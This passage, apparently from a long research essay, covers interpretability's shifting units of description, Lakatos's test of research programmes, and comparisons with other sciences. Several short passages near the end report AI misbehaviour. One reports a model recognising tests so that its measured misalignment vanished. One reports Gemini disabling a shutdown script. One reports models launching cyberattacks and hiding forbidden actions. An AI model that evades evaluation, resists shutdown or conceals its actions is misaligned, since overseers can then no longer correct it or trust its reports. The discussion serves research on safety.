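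Researchers still disagree about whether the mixtures are random. On one view, set out in the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, the proportions vary continuously from cell to cell, so there are no types. Others think that neurons fall into groups with similar responses. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (2019) argues for such groups in an area involved in choosing between rewards, and stresses that whether groups exist is a separate question from whether cells are mixed. If every neuron responded to the same mixture, say two parts *a* to one part *b*, all of them would be mixed but would form a single type.

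The broadest survey, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* by Posani, Wang and colleagues, supports the first view for most of the cortex. It analysed more than 14,000 recorded units from 43 cortical regions of mice doing one task, and found types in only a few regions, all of them primary sensory areas. This fits the history, because Hubel and Wiesel had also worked in a primary sensory area.

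Neurons that don't fall into distinct types can still be organized. *Acquisition of non-olfactory encoding improves odour discrimination in olfactory cortex* (2024) reports that learning produced particular kinds of mixture in the olfactory cortex of mice, mostly smells combined with context or reward. Whether researchers find types can also depend on which cells they count. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) looked for types in a model circuit using two cut-offs. It describes distinct types among the units that a variable influenced very strongly, but mixtures among all the units with any significant response.

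Some neurons even change their tuning during a single response. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that face-selective cells in macaques first use a code suited to detecting faces, then switch together to one suited to telling faces apart. A label such as "face detector" fits the first part of the response but is incomplete after the switch.

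### Superposition is a different kind of mixture

Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron that responds to both cat faces and cars, which became the standard example. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions others that respond to both poetry and dice. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explained polysemanticity using networks small enough to understand completely, and most of the field adopted their explanation.

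One of these networks had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were often active, it kept the two most important and dropped the others. When they were rarely active, it stored all five as directions in a plane, spaced evenly like the points of a pentagon. Suppose only the first feature is active, with strength 1. The network reads each feature by how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction, which gives 1 for the first, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. If it then subtracts 0.31 from each value and sets anything negative to zero, only the first value stays above zero.

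If the first and third features are active together, the scheme fails. Each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and vanishes, while the second reads 0.62 despite being absent. This error, called interference, is tolerable only because the features are rare. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the rest, a given pair is active together on one input in 10,000.

Superposition and mixed selectivity can both produce a neuron that responds to two things, but for opposite reasons. Rigotti's monkeys had hundreds of recorded neurons for a few task variables, so there were enough neurons to represent each variable separately, and the product *ab* was useful in itself. In superposition, the network has too many features for its neurons, and the overlap is a side effect of fitting them in. A researcher who believes in superposition should try to undo the mixture, but doing so in the XOR example would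 discard the cell that makes the task possible. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition, because they could have other causes even though superposition implies them.

In 2023, though, single neurons seemed nearly impossible to interpret. Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale of interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the field turned to SAEs, hoping to recover the underlying features, but the results against simple baselines were disappointing, as described above.

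### The return to neurons

Between its attention layers, a language model has layers of neurons called MLPs. The model multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's own fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total for each token. Researchers comparing SAEs with "neurons" had often used an MLP's output, which is the sum of all its neurons' contributions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with the neurons' activations before they are multiplied and summed.

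They used incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model, Llama 3.1 8B, should continue with "have" rather than "has". They gave each neuron a score:

score = change in the neuron's activation × effect on the answer per unit of activation

The first factor is the change when the subject switches between singular and plural. To estimate the second more reliably than earlier work had, they used a version of the model with its nonlinear steps held fixed. They then kept the neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activation, and tested the original model on new sentences. About 200 of the roughly 460,000 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. SAEs needed about as many features, so the extra training they require gave no advantage in this test.

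The team then traced how a chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Picking neurons by their descriptions makes the explanation tidier than the circuit is, but interventions supported most of it. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Only suppressing the "state" group left the top answer unchanged. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

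Cammarata's essay makes a much broader claim. From a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, it estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can do different things.) The best evidence that researchers had misread the early results comes from InceptionV1, the image model they were studying when they found many of those results. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same.

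Cammarata also trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader concepts, with one neuron covering many kinds of car where a large network had several neurons. Superposition predicts that smaller networks should instead pack more unrelated things into each neuron. The original example of superposition also looks doubtful. In that example, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata found no later neuron that did.

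In this account, much of what still looks polysemantic comes from a neuron's function expanding step by step. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay presents this account as a working hypothesis, and its author works for Goodfire, an interpretability company.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from the same company, provides more measurements. The team used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The team also had AI agents describe neurons, then tested the descriptions in three ways:

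- A model given only a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, at the strong activations where the team ran this test.
- Text written from the description could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

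Passing the last test is the most impressive, because a description that only summarized the known examples wouldn't be expected to beat them. The first test is easier than it sounds, since random text is rarely hard to rule out.

Shone and Dunlap explain some polysemanticity by looking at what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to output "John". It is active for two otherwise unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description covered only its inputs and didn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% or less covers only cases where a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once, not those where it added different concepts in different contexts.

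### Thresholds, texts and the size of the model

Cammarata accepts that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it, and on how closely related two things must be for researchers to count them as one job. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to steam engines. "Iy" and "do it yourself" look like one job to someone who has watched the neuron grow, but a rater who saw only the final examples could reasonably call them two.

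The choice of text also matters, as it did for Bolukbasi's BERT neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations are most needed for novel situations, so researchers should also test them on gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

A third objection comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026). In 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, the group measured how many of the most active neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In the models without a router, the share of neurons needed fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number needed rose with size in every family, because larger models have so many more neurons.

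| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a stricter limit for them, which may explain some of the increase. The group also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out an expert the model uses for every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%.

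These counts are consistent with the 200 neurons in the grammar test, because choosing between "have" and "has" is one narrow decision and preserving all of a model's predictions is a far larger job. But they do limit how much readable neurons can help a person understand a model. Even if each of 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line description, a person couldn't read the explanation of a single token. Arora's team concedes that even its circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and wants automatic ways to group them.

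### Interference between words

Superposition may still occur outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLPs, where it would create too much noise. One reason given is a result from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), which proposed another unit of description, components of a model's weights. Its method found fewer working components in the MLPs than there were neurons, whereas more would be expected if the MLPs were storing many extra features.

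The clearest evidence of interference in a trained language model came in August 2026, two months before Cammarata's essay. Turner and colleagues extended *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) to a real one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, but its residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so the tokens have to share directions. The researchers calculated the direct connection from each token to each possible next token. The strongest connection from "IN" led to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection could only make the model's predictions worse, so there would have been no reason for it to become so strong if training could have set each connection separately.

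This example involves only tokens, so it doesn't depend on an SAE or any other guess about the model's features. To study the whole model, the researchers listed all such connections, including those involving learned features, and found about 331 million. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, from roughly 3.3. But in a random sample, about half the connections were helpful on average, so removing everything useless or harmful would still leave tens of millions of connections in one of the smallest language models anyone studies. The researchers suspect that a better unit of description would make the model simpler to describe. They did not use neurons because they considered neurons polysemantic.

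### Correction or drift

Changing the unit of description is a correction if the new unit explains where the old one failed and supports predictions that hold up in new data. It is drift if researchers only relax their standard for a good description until the failures disappear.

Neuroscience mostly corrected its earlier account of single neurons. Mixed selectivity explained prefrontal cells that tuning could not describe, and neuroscientists kept tuning for the sensory areas where it works. The new account also linked the cells to behaviour, and neuroscientists later found the same link to errors in a different group of neurons in another species. But Rigotti's team described mixed cells as difficult to interpret, and knowing why they are useful doesn't make any one of them easier to label.

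Interpretability's first change, from neurons to learned features, explained polysemantic neurons well, but its main prediction, that SAEs would recover the concepts a model uses, has held up poorly. The second change, back to neurons, looks partly like a correction. Measuring neurons before their outputs mix and looking at what they contribute are better methods whether or not superposition is right, and the results from the retrained InceptionV1 could easily have contradicted Cammarata. Neurons in recent models may also really be cleaner than those in 2023 models. Arora's team suggests that newer designs favour sparse activity, in which case the earlier verdict on neurons was right for the older models.

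The meaning of "one main job" could drift. Researchers who judge whether two things are related after seeing one neuron respond to both can nearly always find a connection. Bolukbasi's annotators saw patterns in random directions about as often as in real neurons. An outside team could repeat that blind comparison on a current model, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

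Practical tests avoid the argument about definitions, and the first results are better than those for SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that chosen neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered. Predicting a model's mistakes from its neurons would be closer to what neuroscience gained. Karvonen's changed-prompt test, in which SAEs gave no help, would be a good place to start.

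## Judging a research programme by its predictions: Lakatos's test

Interpretability researchers have changed their unit of description twice since 2023, from neurons to dictionary entries and partly back again. Both times, they kept believing that a network breaks down into parts a person can understand. The philosopher Imre Lakatos developed a test for when such persistence is reasonable. In his view, scientists may protect a theory from bad results if their changes to it lead to new predictions and some of those predictions come true.

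### The core, the belt and the new fact

Lakatos was answering Karl Popper, who thought a theory is scientific only if its supporters can say what observation would make them abandon it. Lakatos (1978) pointed out in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* that good scientists have rarely behaved like this. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, everybody knew it could not properly explain the motion of the Moon, but he did not withdraw it.

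Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core, the claims that its members refuse to give up. In Newton's programme these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. No prediction follows from the core alone. To predict where a planet will appear tonight, an astronomer also has to assume which other bodies are pulling on it and how the Earth's atmosphere bends its light. Lakatos called these assumptions the protective belt, because when a prediction fails, researchers change one of them and leave the core alone.

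He set out the full test in a long paper in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). It applies to a series of theories, each made by changing the belt of the one before:

- The series shows theoretical progress if each new theory predicts something unexpected that the previous one did not, while still explaining what the previous one got right.
- It shows empirical progress if observations confirm some of these extra predictions.
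- It is degenerating if it lacks either kind of progress, for instance because each change only accommodates the latest bad result.

Lakatos wanted every change to a research programme to add predictions but accepted that confirmations might come only occasionally. He thought scientists should drop a programme's core only for a rival that explains its successes and predicts more.

Astronomy offers two well-matched examples. By the 1840s Uranus had drifted from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, added an unseen planet to its protective belt of assumptions, and calculated the planet's position. In September 1846 Johann Galle searched from Berlin and found Neptune on the first night, within one degree of that position. Le Verrier's figure for its distance from the Sun was wrong by about a fifth, but without Newton's theory nobody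 would have had a reason to look there.

In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same thing with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round the Sun, and this point was moving about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicted. (A second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree.) He proposed one or more bodies even closer to the Sun, and astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan. Several observers reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. Some astronomers then proposed a cloud of dust or small bodies instead, which was harder to rule out.

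In 1915 Einstein explained the movement without any extra planet. According to general relativity, the closest point advances on each orbit by

6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²) radians

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance and e a measure of how stretched its orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 seconds of arc.

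When Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, the hypothesis was as respectable as Neptune had been, since both gave astronomers a place to look for a planet. Only by looking could they learn that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not.

### Which facts count as new

At first, Lakatos counted a fact as new only if nobody knew it yet. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet seen in 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and it did. But by this rule, the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit could not support Einstein's theory of gravity, because astronomers had already known about it for over 50 years, even though physicists regard it as some of the best evidence for the theory.

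Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, suggested in 1973 that a known fact can support a theory if the theorist did not design the theory to explain it. That makes the strength of the evidence depend on the theorist's intentions, and Einstein did hope to explain Mercury's orbit. John Worrall, who later co-edited Lakatos's papers, argued instead that a fact can't support a theory if researchers had to use that fact to build it, for example to set an adjustable number.

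In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which would make Newton's law give the right movement for Mercury. He had picked the last digits to fit Mercury, so Mercury's movement was no evidence for the change. The Moon's motion later ruled it out. Einstein's formula has no number that anyone could adjust this way.

Worrall's rule applies the ban on circular analysis to theories instead of voxels. The philosopher Alan Musgrave, who co-edited the 1970 volume, also proposed that a fact favours a programme only if the rival programme doesn't predict it too. The two rules catch different mistakes, so it makes sense to apply both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos wanted a criterion that classed Soviet Marxism as unscientific. Under Worrall's rule, the fact that his test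 does so is therefore no evidence for the test.

### Meehl's version for psychology

The American psychologist Paul Meehl thought that many theories in clinical and social psychology never got a result as clear as the one that ended belief in Vulcan. Supporters explained away the bad results, opponents weren't impressed by the good ones, and eventually everybody lost interest.

In a 1990 paper on Lakatos, Meehl traced this to the logic of testing. An experimenter derives a prediction from a theory together with several auxiliary theories, and assumes that nothing else is interfering, that the instruments work and that the experiment went to plan. A failed prediction proves only that at least one of these theories or assumptions is false. Astronomers can be fairly sure their telescopes work, but psychologists often have as much reason to doubt the questionnaire as the theory.

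Successful predictions weren't worth much either. Nearly every psychological measure correlates a little with nearly every other, so in a large sample a theory that predicts only the direction of a correlation will be right about half the time even if it is worthless. Meehl proposed scoring a prediction on its precision as well as its accuracy:

score = (1 − D/S) × (1 − I/S)

S is the width of the range of possible results, I is the width of the range the theory allows, and D is the distance by which the actual result misses that range. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so S is 2. A theory that predicts a positive correlation allows half the possible range, so it scores 0.5 if it is right. A theory that predicts a correlation between 0.40 and 0.50 scores 0.93 even if the result is 0.55.

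In Meehl's view, researchers can justifiably blame a failed prediction on auxiliary assumptions only if the theory's earlier risky predictions were right or nearly right. Ego depletion had no such record, so its defenders' preference for longer tasks will count as progress only if they predict an effect and other laboratories then find it.

### How long to wait

Paul Feyerabend raised the main objection to the test. A degenerating programme can recover, so the test can't justify abandoning one unless it includes a time limit. Without a limit, supporters can always wait longer, but any limit is arbitrary and will sometimes end a good programme.

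One of Lakatos's own examples shows that even an 80-year limit would have ended a programme that was basically right. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5 times hydrogen's, and better measurements did not bring it closer to a whole number. A century later, physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with about three of weight 35 for every one of weight 37, which gives an average of 35.5.

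Lakatos replied that he was judging programmes' records, not advising researchers. Researchers may stick with a degenerating programme if they admit its record and accept the risk, but he added that journals may refuse their papers and foundations may refuse them money. His judgement therefore still works as advice, because few programmes can recover without money and a foundation has to decide when to stop funding them.

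The reply gives an individual scientist little guidance. It works better for funders, who have to divide a budget anyway and can shrink a programme's share without ending it. They can also set a deadline for a particular prediction, which is much easier to justify than a deadline for a whole programme. If Prout's supporters had promised that purer samples of chlorine would give an atomic weight of 35 or 36 by 1850, everyone could have seen that they were wrong about the samples without deciding whether they were wrong about atoms.

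### What interpretability researchers assume

In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues stated the assumptions of mechanistic interpretability as three claims, which they called speculative. The claims are that networks contain features people can understand, that weights connect these features into circuits people can also understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The first two claims are the programme's hard core. The third has proved open to revision, since few neurons behave consistently even across models that differ only in their starting weights.

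Assumptions about where the features are and what form they take belong to the belt. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that labelling single neurons assumes a one-to-one match between neurons and properties, which nothing guarantees, and that using linear probes assumes networks store properties as linear patterns. When such an assumption fails, a researcher can keep the core and look for the features elsewhere. The table lists the main changes to the belt.

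| Change | Problem it dealt with | What it newly predicted | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Neurons with unrelated triggers | Smaller networks pack more unrelated things into each neuron | Failed in Cammarata's image networks |
| SAE dictionaries | Features that overlap across neurons | Dictionary entries match the model's concepts and make sturdier detectors | Mostly failed |
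| Interference weights | Strong connections with no apparent use | Trained language models contain connections that are useless or harmful | Held in a one-layer model |
| Return to neurons | Disappointing SAEs | With a better architecture, nearly all neurons are readable | Held in an image model, disputed for language models |
| Narrower goals | Slow progress | Nothing about networks | None |

Narrowing the goal may be wise, but it does not count as theoretical progress on its own, because it adds no prediction about how networks work.

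Superposition also implied that circuits that spread a feature across unrelated neurons and then recover it would be common. Cammarata never saw a second example after the one published in 2020, and knows of nobody who has published one.

Interference weights are interpretability's strongest candidate for a confirmed prediction like that of Neptune. Anthropic researchers noticed that Claude 3.5 Haiku had many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suggested interference as the cause without further evidence, and Turner and colleagues later identified specific cases of it in a trained model. But the prediction was not very risky, because a model with far more tokens than dimensions can hardly avoid some interference.

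### Sorting the successes

Some of the programme's predictions were riskier. In 2022 Li and colleagues trained a small language model on move lists from the board game Othello. Complicated probes could read the state of the board from its activations, but linear probes did badly, which seemed to contradict the assumption that networks store features as linear patterns. Nanda and colleagues (2023) kept the assumption and looked for a different feature. They found that the model tracked which pieces belonged to the player about to move, rather than which were black, and that linear probes could read this very accurately. This explanation was fitted after the fact, but the researchers then used the linear patterns to change the board position stored in the model, and its next moves were mostly legal on the altered board.

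Olsson and colleagues (2022) tested a circuit in a similar way. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, normally need two layers. If they cause models' sudden improvement at using earlier text during training, then one-layer models should improve in the same way when their architecture is changed to let a single layer form induction heads. One-layer models with this change did show the sudden improvement.

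Smith and the rest of Google DeepMind's interpretability team use another prediction as an example. If a single pattern of activity controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, then removing the pattern should stop the refusals, and it does. Under Musgrave's condition, though, the prediction earns less credit, because Hendrycks and others who practise representation engineering would have predicted the same thing, and they study patterns across many neurons without expecting readable circuits.

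Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that knowing a model's mechanisms lets researchers anticipate its behaviour in untested situations. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when it had a "phone" label stuck on it. Researchers explained this by neurons that respond both to things and to written words. In Kästner and Crook's account, this explanation came after the mistake had been found. But researchers also used a CLIP neuron to make a prediction. The neuron responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so its discoverers put dollar signs over a picture of a dog, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

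Other documented predictions have been less successful. DeepMind's team expected detectors built from SAE entries to work better on unfamiliar prompts, but was mostly wrong. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks. He also set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In December 2026, Anthropic's team still described monitoring for unspoken misalignment as a research direction.

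Interpretability's most useful result may be one that nobody can fully explain. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, opened a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this case. The result helped safety, provided that the subtraction did not itself cause some of the bad behaviour, but it is not evidence for readable circuits, because the researchers did not use any.

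The rival approach, which studies only what goes into a model and what comes out, has also had successes. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems. DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always allowed it.

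By Lakatos's test, the claim that networks contain some readable features and circuits has been progressive. The claim that researchers can break a whole network down into such parts was degenerating until at least mid-2026, because researchers kept adding auxiliary assumptions while its main predictions failed. Cammarata's results could change that. But researchers can't use Meehl's formula to score the 90% estimate for readable neurons until someone sets the threshold for weak activations before looking at a new model.

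### Two laboratories change course

DeepMind's team said disappointment was one reason for its turn to pragmatic interpretability in December 2025. It had spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of SAEs without knowing what score would be good enough. Near-complete reverse-engineering still looked far out of reach, partly because networks' backup routes muddle the results of experiments. The team also saw new opportunities, because recent models do things worth investigating, such as recognising tests and gaming their objectives. The change was gradual, and Nanda had already moved away from the hope of full reverse-engineering when Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025.

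A year later, Lindsey gave examples of the safety problems behind Anthropic's shift. AI models, including Claude, had launched cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they had been forbidden to take. Claude Mythos 5.2 was also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

Critics can interpret both changes as giving up the core. DeepMind accepts in its post that the new approach is something broader, not mechanistic interpretability. A commenter on Smith's post had left interpretability off a 2021 list of safety problems and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The omission counts as a prediction, but it is too vague to score well by Meehl's standard. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric.

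On a friendlier interpretation, the laboratories have given the programme better tests. DeepMind's team wants to test each project on a task with a checkable result, such as finding a hidden aim that other researchers have trained into a model, or predicting which change to a prompt will stop a bad behaviour. It would judge ambitious reverse-engineering the same way. Its partial answer to Feyerabend is to explore an idea for about two weeks, then look for a task that the findings help with, extending the exploration no more than once.

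Another commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, especially not within ten years. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and wants part of the field to keep doing it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

The more favourable interpretation fits what the teams wrote. Full reverse-engineering is a goal, not one of the claims that make up the hard core. DeepMind's team gave up that goal without denying that networks contain readable features and circuits, and said it could not rule out success with more time and money. Investing less is a reasonable response to a degenerating programme that might recover. The decision to do so is only modest evidence against the core, because a team facing urgent safety problems might have switched even if decomposition had been going well.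 DeepMind's decision is the stronger evidence of the two, since lack of progress was one of its stated reasons.

However, success on the new tasks won't necessarily support the core, because a team can do many of them with simple probes, prompts and a model's written reasoning. To test the core, researchers need tasks where knowing the mechanism yields a prediction that studying behaviour alone does not. Shone and Dunlap may have found one. They examined methods that are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and concluded from its neurons and other tests that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead. If they are right, researchers should be able to predict from the neurons which adjustments will restore the knowledge, and then test the prediction.

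## What separated the fields that matured from the programmes that ended

Lakatos judged a research programme by its own predictions. A funder can also look at what happened to other sciences after their findings began to fail. In the table, a programme "held up" if its central effect or method survived its decisive tests and "failed" if it did not. A failed programme "ended" if specialists largely gave it up. A field is "open" if nobody has yet shown that its newer findings are reliable.

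| Case | Unit | What the correction found | Outcome | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose cluster tests on brain scans | Instrument | False clusters in 20% to 40% of typical analyses | Repaired | Stricter thresholds, permutation tests |
| Circular brain–trait correlations | Instrument | Links often real but overstated | Rarer | More regions chosen in advance |
| Brain maps of simple tasks | Programme | Noise can look like activity, but strong responses show up in 20 people | Held up | Routine correction for multiple comparisons |
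| Small studies linking brains to traits | Programme | Median correlation of 0.01 | Failed, but continues | Larger shared datasets |
| Candidate genes for depression | Programme | No better than the rest of the genome | Ended | Genome-wide scans |
| Ego depletion | Programme | Effects of 0.10 or less in three multi-laboratory tests | Failed, but continues | Proposals for more tiring tasks |
| Social priming | Programme | No success in 52 independent replications | Failed | Kahneman admitted misplaced faith |
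| Duke's drug-response signatures | Programme | No better than chance without the errors | Ended | Rules on locking tests |
| Breast-cancer risk signatures | Programme | Most reflect cell growth, but some still predict outcomes | Held up | Trials in thousands of new patients |
| Brain imaging | Field | Lenient statistics, small samples | Matured for task maps | More data sharing |
| Human genetics | Field | Few early gene–disease links replicated | Matured | Consortia, a far stricter threshold |
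| Cancer gene-expression testing | Field | Overfitting, undetected errors | Matured | Fixed tests, checked in trials |
| Single-neuron recording | Field | Many neurons respond to mixtures | Matured | Descriptions of whole populations |
| Machine learning | Field | Many gains vanished with equal tuning | Matured | Fairer comparisons, much larger models |
| Psychology | Field | A third to a half of findings replicated | Open | Registered reports, many-laboratory experiments |
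| Laboratory cancer biology | Field | Median effect fell 85% | Open | Public replication projects |

It is still unclear whether psychology has matured, because its largest replication project tested papers from 2009 to 2018, which are too old to show whether most of the reforms worked. The same is true of laboratory cancer biology, where nobody has repeated the big replication projects on recent papers.

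Only two of the five failed programmes clearly ended, and in both cases something besides failed replications helped to end them. Geneticists could switch to a better method. At Duke, a funder demanded the data, and a newsletter exposed a false CV. Ego depletion research has had neither a better method to replace it nor that kind of outside scrutiny, and some specialists still work on it.

### Six candidate explanations

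The simplest explanation is that the fields that matured were studying real effects large enough to detect. This fits the brain maps, but it fits genetics less well, which matured even though most of the variants linked to depression raise risk by less than 5%. Effect size is also hard to use in a forecast, because researchers learned how small the ego depletion effect was only from the tests it failed. Interpretability does well on effect size, since switching off or swapping a component often changes a model's output drastically, although some analyses also find large effects in random networks.

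A better instrument made the difference in genetics, where cheap chips replaced guesses about genes. But microarrays produced both Duke's failed signatures and MammaPrint, and the same kind of scanner produced both the surgical maps and the failed biomarkers. Interpretability researchers can already read every activation exactly, but their main new instrument, the SAE, has disappointed. They need a good unit to measure more than they need more measurements.

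Pooling samples also rescued genetics, but it undermined research on ego depletion, where the combined data from 36 laboratories showed an effect close to zero. A large pool makes it clear whether an effect holds up. Interpretability researchers have enough prompts to test a claim about one model, but no consortium seems to have tested a method on hundreds of separately trained networks.

An outside criterion of success is a result that researchers can't adjust to suit their theory, such as whether a patient's cancer spreads. All five matured fields had one. *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025) offers some broader evidence. It tracked citations to 28,504 biomedical subfields and counted a sudden, steep drop as a collapse. A blog post of the same title reports that subfields closer to clinical use were less likely to collapse.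 Laboratory cancer biology is the counterexample. Trials in patients are as strict a criterion as any, but they come years later and test a drug rather than the paper that inspired it. Interpretability has outside criteria for tools that detect, steer or find planted aims, but none for whether an explanation is correct, and it is weaker on this factor than on any other that seems to matter.

Publishing reforms seem to have mattered less. Psychology has reformed more than most fields and its outcome is still undecided, while machine learning prospered without registered reports. Interpretability has made little progress on such reforms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* still lists preregistration, standard measures of effect size and shared recordings of activations as things that would help the field accumulate knowledge. Machine learning's example suggests that interpretability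 could do well without them.

The last candidate is having users who suffer the consequences of a field's mistakes. In *How can we make sound replication decisions?*, Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) argue that replication deserves the most funding where an error could do the most harm, as with a vaccine for billions of people. Bayer and Amgen had strong reasons to check published findings, but they kept the details to themselves and the literature stayed largely uncorrected. Research funders may also react slowly. According to the blog post on Kang's study, more than 80% of collapsed subfields kept receiving new grants. Interpretability again meets the condition only in part, because AI companies suffer the consequences of only some of their tools' mistakes.

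None of the six by itself separates the fields in the table that matured from the programmes that ended, partly because the process that matures a field often ends some of its programmes. In genetics, large samples discredited the candidate genes and confirmed many results of genome-wide scans. In cancer testing, data from new patients exposed the worthless signatures and supported the good ones. A field seems to mature when it has a check that researchers can't adjust afterwards, enough data for the check to be informative, and at least one programme that passes. By that rule, some failed programmes are a normal part of maturing, but a field can't mature if all its programmes fail.

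The rule is only a hypothesis, because it comes from the same cases that it explains, which is circular analysis again. Six yes-or-no factors allow 64 combinations. If seven fields each have a different combination, some rule based on those factors will fit their outcomes perfectly, whatever the outcomes were.

### How interpretability differs from the other cases

Interpretability researchers have several advantages that would have helped most of the other fields:

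- They have full access to the system. Rigotti's team recorded 237 neurons from two monkeys, whereas anyone with a model's weights can record all of its neurons on any input.
- They can work on exact copies. If two laboratories disagree about the same model, the specimen is not to blame.
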